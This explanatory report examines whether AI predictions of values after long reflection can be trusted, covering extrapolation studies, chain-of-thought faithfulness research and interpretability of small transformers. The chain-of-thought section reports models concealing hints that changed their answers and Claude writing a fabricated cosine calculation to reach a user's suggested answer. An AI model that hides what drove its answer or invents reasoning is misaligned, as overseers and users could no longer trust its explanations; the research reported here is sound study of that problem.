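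### The extrapolator's circle

Understanding a mechanism in one group helps predict what will happen in another only if the mechanism works the same way in both. Suppose toxicologists find that a chemical causes cancer in rats and want to know whether it does in people too. The rat results are relevant only if the same processes occur in people. But if the toxicologists already knew how those processes work in people, they wouldn't need the rat results. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

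Predictions about deep idealization face the same circularity. Researchers who understood how a weekend of discussion changes people's minds could apply their theory to a thousand years of discussion only if they knew that people's minds would keep changing in the same way. But if they knew that much about the thousand years, they would hardly need to study the weekend.

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the animal. They then compare the animal with humans only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. They can often focus on the later steps, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens later. If every route to the outcome passes through one step, comparing that step may be enough. *Models and mechanisms*, which proposes this method, says that any account of extrapolation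 must work even when animals and humans differ in relevant ways and researchers have only limited information about humans.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mould poison that is much more carcinogenic in rats than in mice. To learn which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers compared what happens to the poison in each species. All three species convert it into the same product. Mice then detoxify this product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats, the product attaches to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers saw the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide.

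Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that this doesn't escape the circle. Each comparison required a study of human material, which they think made the rodent study redundant. They also complain that some of the human evidence came from blood samples rather than patients' health. These objections conflict, because if the human evidence was too limited to show that the poison gives people cancer, the rat study still added something.

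Their other objections are harder to answer. Researchers often miss part of a mechanism, as they did with the heart drugs, and may be wrong about which step is the bottleneck. Mechanisms can also behave differently outside the laboratory. In laboratory tests, for example, the herbal remedy St John's wort activates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study suggested that it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroids. Some drugs even have opposite effects in different people, as when an epilepsy drug causes seizures.

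Howick and colleagues still think that knowing the mechanism can be useful, often as a reason to doubt an extrapolation. For example, benoxaprofen worked in trials with people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. Because the liver breaks down the drug and frail elderly people have weaker livers, doctors could have suspected that the trial results didn't apply to this group. Doubting an extrapolation requires less knowledge than trusting it, because one important difference is enough to raise doubt, while trust requires some confidence that there are none.

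Trott, a language-model researcher, argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many problems in the study of these models are also about the limits of extrapolation. When a model predicts what people would value after long reflection, the circle arises for both the model and the people it makes predictions about. Researchers can at least try to examine the model while it answers, but they can't examine people who have reflected for a thousand years, and they have no substitute comparable to the human cells that the toxicologists could study.

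### New people and new gambles

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) directly compares predictors with and without an economic theory, using data on how people value gambles. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. Participants stated each gamble's *certainty equivalent*, which is the guaranteed sum they considered equally attractive. For example, someone might value a 50 percent chance of winning $10 at $3.

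The economists compared two theories with two machine-learning methods. In expected utility theory, people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and one adjustable number represents their dislike of risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four adjustable numbers, which represent how people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression, look for patterns without assuming any economic theory.

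When the economists trained and tested the methods on different answers from the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. But their advantage was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility theory.

The economists then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they compared each error with the best that any of the methods could do after training on the new group itself. If $e_m(A \to B)$ is the error of method $m$ when it learns from group $A$ and predicts group $B$, its *normalized transfer error* is

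$$\frac{e_m(A \to B)}{\min_k e_k(B \to B)}$$

A value of 1 means the method did as well as the best method trained on the new group. The middle 90 percent of values ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes transferred as well as the theory, but its worst failures were much worse. The gap was smaller when the economists trained the methods on three groups instead of one, so more varied data can partly make up for the lack of a theory.

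The machine-learning methods, including the random forest, could handle new people but had trouble with new gambles. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that offered nearly the same gambles in 30 countries, and among these groups all the methods had very similar transfer errors.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree, the building block of a random forest. If the tree is trained only on people valuing a 50 percent chance of $10 at $3, it will predict $3 for every gamble, even one that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise. That gamble never pays less than $10. Expected utility theory, trained on the same single answer, predicts about $10.80, and the correct answer in the example is $11.

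Similarly, success at predicting the results of deliberative polls in many countries would show that a model can handle new people, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can handle new kinds of arguments. The theories' success also shows that partial understanding can be useful. Both capture a relationship between prizes, probabilities and choices that roughly holds for new gambles too, even though neither describes what happens in someone's brain.

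The economists also worked out how much past errors can guarantee about future ones. They calculated an upper limit from the errors in earlier transfers, giving more weight to groups that resemble the new one. The error for a new group stays within this limit with a probability of at least

$$\tau \, \frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of groups, $r$ is the number used for training at a time, and $\tau$ is the percentile of past errors that sets the limit. $\Gamma$ measures how different the new cases may be, so if it is 5, any kind of group can be up to five times more or less common among the new cases than among the old ones. With 44 groups, one training group and the 95th percentile, the guarantee is 91 percent when old and new cases come from the same source ($\Gamma = 1$), 59 percent when $\Gamma$ is 5, and 28 percent when $\Gamma$ is 10. Weekend polls could never include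 a case of a thousand years of reflection, so no finite $\Gamma$ would be large enough and this method would guarantee nothing about such a case.

### Weak storms and strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether success in mild cases carries over to extreme ones. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They removed the quarter of its training data that contained strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 to 5, and trained new copies on the rest.

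For comparison, the researchers trained one version on all the data and another on data with the same amount removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. They trained two more versions on data that left out strong cyclones from just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

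Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The cyclones in the test had pressures below 970 hectopascals, but the copies trained without strong cyclones had no examples below 988 in the tropics. Their forecasts barely went below 980. When they started from an already strong cyclone, they predicted it would weaken towards the range in their training data. They forecast Hurricane Lee of 2023, a Category 5 storm, as a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. The copies trained on randomly reduced data did about as well as those trained on everything, so having less data did not cause the failure. Predictor B in the street-lamp example couldn't go beyond familiar opinions either.

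The usual tests didn't reveal the problem. The copies trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

The model did generalize from one ocean to another. Copies trained on strong cyclones from elsewhere, but none from the western Pacific, predicted that every tested cyclone in the western Pacific would intensify, in many cases to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of 13 cyclones, they did about as well as the copies trained on all the data. Copies trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also did much better in the Atlantic than copies trained without any strong cyclones.

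All the copies were trained on storms outside the tropics with very low pressures, but this didn't help with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Training on storms with a similar mechanism was therefore more useful than training on storms with similar pressures.

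Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side represents the pressure force, using gravity $g$ and the change in the height $Z$ of a pressure surface with distance $r$ from the centre. On the right, $V$ is the wind speed and $f$ reflects the earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts of both the successful and the failed copies lacked this balance. So testing whether a copy had learned this physics would not have shown which copies could handle extreme cyclones.

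The experiment covered only one AI model and one kind of extreme weather, although Sun and colleagues expect similar models to have the same problem. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites research in which physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes. This suggests that physical equations can still help when predictions go beyond the data.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

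Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing the force that kept them in orbit. Newton's law of gravitation later explained those orbits and could answer other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. For systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

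According to Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the network used anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of forces and had it predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. They repeated this search for five samples and got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance has no effect. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

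This doesn't prove the network contained no trace of the law, because the further training may have failed to use it. The researchers also gave a smaller version of the task to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which mostly did badly. But these models are from 2025, and the researchers hadn't told them the numbers were forces.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks may instead learn little more than they need to predict what comes next. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks almost always predicted legal next moves. When the researchers trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often misplaced pieces, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones.

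A model trained on deliberative weekends could have the same problem. Suppose two people always reach the same opinion by Sunday evening, one because she cares about her taxes and the other because he cares about moths. The model could predict both people's Sunday opinions without distinguishing their concerns, even if those concerns would lead them to opposite conclusions after a year.

### Why some predictions held up

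An explanation was only as reliable as its least tested step. Physicists had tested Newton's law in many ways, and economists had compared their theories with people's actual choices. Heart doctors had checked that their drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but not that suppressing them saved lives. A theory of how people change their minds over a weekend could have a similar gap if longer reflection involves steps that don't happen in a weekend.

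Predictions also did better when the new cases followed the same process as the old ones. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about Atlantic cyclones to the Pacific because cyclones work in much the same way in both oceans. Predictions about a thousand years of reflection would have this advantage only if human reflection keeps working in much the same way as it gets deeper.

Researchers could copy the cyclone experiment with deliberative polls. They could train a model only on participants whose opinions didn't change much, then test whether it can predict large changes. They could also train it on one-day discussions and test it on ones that last several months. Failure would be a good reason not to trust the model's predictions about deeper reflection, but success would be only mildly encouraging.

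In all four fields, people could check the predictions against the truth. The participants named their prices, the storms reached their full strength, and physicists already knew the law of gravitation. The heart researchers stopped using two drugs once they saw how many patients were dying. We will never have a result like these to correct a wrong prediction about what people would value after a thousand years of reflection.

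## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its prediction?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Reading it is the easiest way to find out how a model reached a prediction, but the text may not reflect what produced the answer. In the street-lamp example, predictor B could shift everyone's predicted views towards those of better-educated residents, then write that taxes, moths and burglaries would change their minds. A reader could not distinguish this explanation from predictor A's. Experiments have found that models often leave out something that changed their answer, although the rate varies widely between models and ways of measuring it.

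### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithful reasoning is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The faithfulness rate is

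$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the model attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Questions on which the model ignores the hint don't count. A model may also choose option C by chance, so *CRoS* (2026) uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning made models rely more on such hints, the models mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

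Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The table shows how often they acknowledged the hint, as measured by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program counted any reasoning with certain keywords as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

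| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
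| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice as high as in the 2025 test, but this doesn't show the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. Comparing older and newer models from the same company gives better evidence of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did better than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did better than the older QwQ-32B, whichever way Young judged them. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

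How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79 percent of the hints that supposedly came from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 54 percent of those that cited a professor's opinion and 36 percent of those that cited the model's own earlier answer. Users who ask for predictions about values often reveal what they hope to hear, and a model that shifts its prediction to agree with them may well not mention it.

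Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Most hint tests use wrong hints, so they may overstate how often models mention shortcuts that work. Predictor B's shortcut has worked on every weekend anyone has tested, which makes it more like a helpful hint.

Asking models to be more open doesn't easily solve the problem. When researchers told 11 models to report any hints, the models often reported hints that weren't there, with a false positive rate of 68 percent.

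### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's computation involves too many simultaneous influences for any short text to list. When they applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test, much of it passed, more than half for some models. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a deception, but someone who relies on the reasoning to predict the model's next answer can still go wrong if the omitted influence changed the answer.

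In another kind of test, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then have the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the altered part. In early experiments with Claude models, these changes affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task well, and research in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

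*Position* (2026) describes a third test, in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model predicts that 55 percent of the town will support switching off the lamps and writes that lower taxes will persuade them. Researchers could remove the tax saving from the briefing papers and ask again. If the model still predicts 55 percent, and nothing has replaced the tax saving, its explanation was wrong. Researchers could use this test even on questions about a thousand years of reflection, because they only need to check whether the prediction changes, not whether it is correct. A model that passed would be consistent with its stated reasons, though it could still be wrong about people.

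Models also respond to influences that no researcher planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated which numbers a short program could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

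Karvonen and colleagues ran most of these tests on models that answered without reasoning first. In reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. They also warn that success in hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions, citing a training method that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general questions. They had more success training models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the improvement extended to new kinds of prompts.

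### Carrying the one

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the method it used. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another calculated that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. The network combined these results to produce 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

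Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written beforehand is equally unreliable. The explanation describes a valid way to add, and anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95. But it is a poor guide to when Claude will make mistakes, because Claude's actual method, combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, can go wrong in ways that carrying the one can't.

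The same researchers found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning written before an answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the root in much the way it described. In another problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5, then wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one, but a similar suggestion didn't change its result for the square root.

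A question about what people would value after a thousand years of reflection is more like the cosine problem, because the model may have no way to work out the answer and the user may have made clear which answer they expect.

### Principled language

Studies of moral reasoning have looked mostly at what models write and whether it fits their choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life. Other models then sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stage want to avoid punishment, those at Stage 4 appeal to rules and social order, and those at Stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

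Eighty-six percent of the models' responses were at Stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20 percent of people's. About half of people's responses are at Stage 4, compared with 10 percent of the models'. Smaller models used nearly as much principled language as larger ones. Telling a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Most models' choices broadly fitted their reasons. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons based on high principles and then made choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of Stages 3 and 4. The researchers suggest that training has led models to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

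The evidence for this is weak. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so it is unclear how a choice by itself could belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues also treat models' staying at the same stage across dilemmas as a sign of rigidity, but a careful philosopher might appeal to principles in all six dilemmas and still reason differently about each. They acknowledge that training rewards the kind of language Kohlberg's highest stages describe, and that the models that sorted the responses into stages had similar training.

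The models gave their own views in this study and did not predict anyone else's. But a model that used the same language when predicting people's views would probably overestimate how much abstract principles influence people.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being. The theory with the most points changed in 55 to 58 percent of moves from one step to the next, and only 16 to 18 percent of answers had the same leading theory throughout.

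The changes of theory may be less chaotic than they sound, because the leading theory often received only about a third of the points, so a small shift could count as a change. One of the four steps also told the models to consider several perspectives. In a separate experiment, models that reasoned in steps matched the expected answers 61 percent of the time when they could mix theories and 53 percent when they had to use just one. The scoring model gave most changes of theory very low marks for justification, but human reviewers considered 94 percent of a small sample justified.

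Huang and colleagues also used probes, simple programs that look for information in a network's internal activity, to predict the mix of theories in each step. By one measure, the probes' error was 17 to 22 percent lower than the error from guessing based only on the step's position. So the moral vocabulary corresponds to something inside the models, but the theories a model mentions may not have decided its answer.

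### Finding and defending moral reasons

A model can't work like predictor A unless it can recognize which considerations matter. Kilov and colleagues had members of the public compare six models' moral analyses with those of ordinary people. On 12 published scenarios, every model did at least as well as the ordinary people. On 12 new scenarios, which buried the important facts among irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model were worse than ordinary people at picking out what mattered. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of models and found that the vast majority used scenarios that made the important facts obvious.

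Professional philosophers did no better than other people in the second experiment. Either philosophers have no special skill at this, or the members of the public who judged the analyses couldn't recognize it. The second possibility would be a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model's moral reasoning by reading it.

Newer models no longer seem to have trouble with irrelevant details. Seth Lazar, who worked on both experiments, describes a larger test with 1,000 scenarios in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* Adding irrelevant details or a surrounding chat made little difference to which moral considerations the models identified. The test could detect the problem, since a much smaller model became badly confused, but Lazar cautions that it may not be hard enough to distinguish the better models.

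Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that earlier tests underestimated models. MoReBench asked models to analyse a case, then scored their analyses against philosophers' lists of what a good analysis should contain. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing such lists, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' considerations.

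Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. Rewriting these criteria raised the average score from 71 to 89 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from the new criteria being easier to meet, since even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89 percent. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models make judgments for the right reasons. A model could know that night nurses' interests matter without using that knowledge to reach its prediction.

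*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested whether models could defend their moral arguments, partly in response to the facsimile problem. Nine models were given 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer. Another model identified the type of argument in each response and asked the critical questions that suit that type. For an argument from analogy, for example, a critic should ask whether the two cases differ in an important way. Two models then scored the answers, and when they disagreed about whether a defence had failed, people decided.

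Most defences held up, but the failure rate varied by model. It was between 1 and 13 percent for seven of the models, 55 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51 percent for Llama 3.3. In the weak defences, the models usually added qualifications under questioning and rarely contradicted themselves outright. Some of these qualifications may have been sensible, since the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous dilemmas.

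Henselmans and colleagues also compared the model's reasoning before each verdict with the justification it then gave the user. The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications. In 20 to 42 percent of dilemmas, depending on the model, the main type of argument in the justification differed from that in the reasoning. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would think the models gave more weight to consequences than their earlier reasoning suggested.

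Outsiders can't make this comparison properly for some of the best models. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided only summaries of theirs, which can also be unfaithful.

Henselmans and colleagues regard the results as evidence against the strongest version of the facsimile problem, in which a model's argument collapses as soon as someone questions its steps. But being able to defend an argument doesn't show that the argument produced the verdict. Lazar points out that current models can easily produce justifications for any side of an issue, and thinks coherence across many cases would be better evidence that a model's reasons guide it.

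Lazar and colleagues tested coherence by having models choose between two statements at a time. They made seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from less to more desirable, and compared every version with the same alternatives. If a model prefers saving ten lives to some alternative, for example, it should prefer saving a hundred at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, while a model without the usual further training scored 10 percent. Models seemed more coherent on subjects close to their training. If that pattern holds, their stated reasons will be least informative on the unfamiliar questions that long reflection would raise.

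### What can a reader conclude about deep reflection?

Written reasoning can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Suppose a model predicts that a century of reflection would turn the town against switching off the lamps, and writes out the night nurses' argument. The council can put that argument to residents now and see whether it persuades them. This would give the council some evidence about a prediction it couldn't otherwise test. The evidence would be limited, because people who reject the argument now might accept it after decades of thinking about related questions.

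If the reasoning is faithful, a reader can also look for the exact point where the model misjudged people. Long reasoning makes this difficult even when every step is understandable. If a prediction depends on 1,000 steps and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Several lines of argument can support the same conclusion, so it may still be right if one of them contains a mistake. But a reader would have to check very carefully before trusting a long chain of claims about what people would think next.

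At some point the reader can no longer follow the reasoning, just as Carlsmith couldn't judge Galaxy Joe's reasons. A reader who trusts the later steps because the earlier ones were sound is relying on a track record again.

A model's argument can be good even if it doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion. Readers can assess an argument that eating animals is wrong without knowing how the model came up with it, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. If the argument holds up, readers can accept its conclusion, but they have gained little reason to trust the model's next conclusion without checking it.

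A good argument that eating animals is wrong doesn't show that people would come to believe its conclusion, because people can reject good arguments and accept bad ones. To support the prediction that they would believe it, the reader also needs evidence about what persuades people, and the model's explanation provides none if it is made up.

Readers should also be careful about relying on how convincing an argument feels. Henselmans and colleagues cite research in which leading models were more persuasive in live debates than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win. One precaution is to ask the model for its best argument for the opposite prediction. If the two arguments seem equally convincing, neither is much evidence for the prediction it supports.

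People also give reasons that didn't influence them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. We still trust other people's judgment on many things, mainly because we have long experience of them, as Carlsmith has of his friend Bob.

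Someone who took the shoppers' explanations at face value would not have predicted which stockings they chose. A model that predicts what people would come to value might likewise have to account for influences that those people would deny.

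## Can a model's internal workings foretell its behaviour on unseen cases?

A model's internal workings can sometimes foretell its behaviour on unseen cases, at least in small models. Researchers have trained hundreds of tiny networks that all passed the same test, looked inside them, and predicted fairly well which rule each would follow on cases outside the test. In a larger language model, checking whether the usual intermediate steps had taken place helped tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar questions. But an explanation of a network can fit every familiar case and still fail on new ones, and many incompatible explanations can fit the same network.

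### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, recreated the problem of predictors A and B on a small scale. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the labels equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones at any point when read from left to right.

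Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ brackets of a string of length $n$. The counting rule requires

$$o(n) = c(n)$$

and the nesting rule adds the condition

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \le n$$

Every training string followed both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". The string "())(" follows the counting rule, because it has two brackets of each kind, but breaks the nesting rule, because its third bracket closes one that was never opened.

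Li and colleagues varied the number of layers in the networks, the random starting point, the order of the training strings and several other settings. All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind, but those scores did not predict how the networks would label 1,000 strings like "())(". Sixty-six labelled every string true, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight labelled at least 90 percent of them false, which is close to the nesting rule, though only three labelled all of them false. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting point or the order of the training strings altered a network's result by more than 90 percentage points.

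Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled about half of the false ones.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training. In their account, the networks first learned to use the opening symbol, then learned to override this shortcut on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that tends to remove parts a network doesn't need. Many other single-layer networks also seemed to use the shortcut for part of their training and then stop.

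A value predictor that weighed considerations properly in weekend polls could fall back on a shortcut for stranger questions in the same way.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues looked at a network's *attention heads* to forecast which rule it would follow. These parts of a transformer give more weight to some positions in a text than to others, and so determine where the network takes information from. They recorded the weights at the end of each familiar string, where the network produces its output.

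They wanted to know whether any head distinguished *violations*, their term for positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. In "()))", the third and fourth brackets are violations. They called a head *hierarchical* if it separated violations from all other positions in at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both.

Nearly all of these heads were of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to violations. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. Both types give more weight to the last two brackets of "()))". In "())(", the last bracket makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets equal again, so it is not a violation. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to the third bracket there, and a sign-matching head gives more weight to the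 other three.

No single-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with at least one hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings false. But only 68 percent of the networks that behaved this way had such a head, so using it to predict the behaviour would have missed about a third of them.

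The number of layers and the weight decay strongly affected which rule a network learned, so someone who knew these settings could also have made a good guess. Li and colleagues therefore compared several methods on networks held back for testing. The table shows how often each method would rank a randomly chosen network that learned the nesting rule above one that didn't. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

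| Information used | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 85% | 73% |
| General statistics about attention | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings alone | 95% | 54% |

Training settings were the best guide to how a network would behave on unseen cases when the researchers already had results for networks trained the same way. Without such results, the settings were almost useless, but examining the networks' internals still helped. Such results are usually missing for a new language model, because its developers have changed how they train it.

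The researchers found a similar sign among 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. These networks had learned from sentences such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", where moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Networks with a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary were more likely to get such sentences right. Of the networks with such a head, 76 percent mostly followed the grammatical rule, and they made up 85 percent of all the networks that did.

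### A sign that works against the rule

Li and colleagues used ablation to test the natural explanation that the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less well, as expected. But networks with heads that were sign-matching on the unfamiliar strings followed it better, so those heads had been hindering the rule-following that their presence predicted.

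Part of a model can be good evidence of a behaviour it works against, just as a fire engine outside a house is good evidence of a fire even though the crew is there to put it out. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

A head's role also depended on the data. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The reversal appeared only when they used unfamiliar strings to classify the heads. In the English networks, ablating the telling heads made almost no difference.

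The effect of ablation on familiar strings was also a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. The ablation, which spread attention evenly, reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues think the networks may contain backup mechanisms that make up for the damage on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere. So if disabling the part of a model that seems to weigh arguments didn't change the model's predictions for weekend polls, that part could still matter for predictions about longer reflection.

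### Checking the intermediate steps

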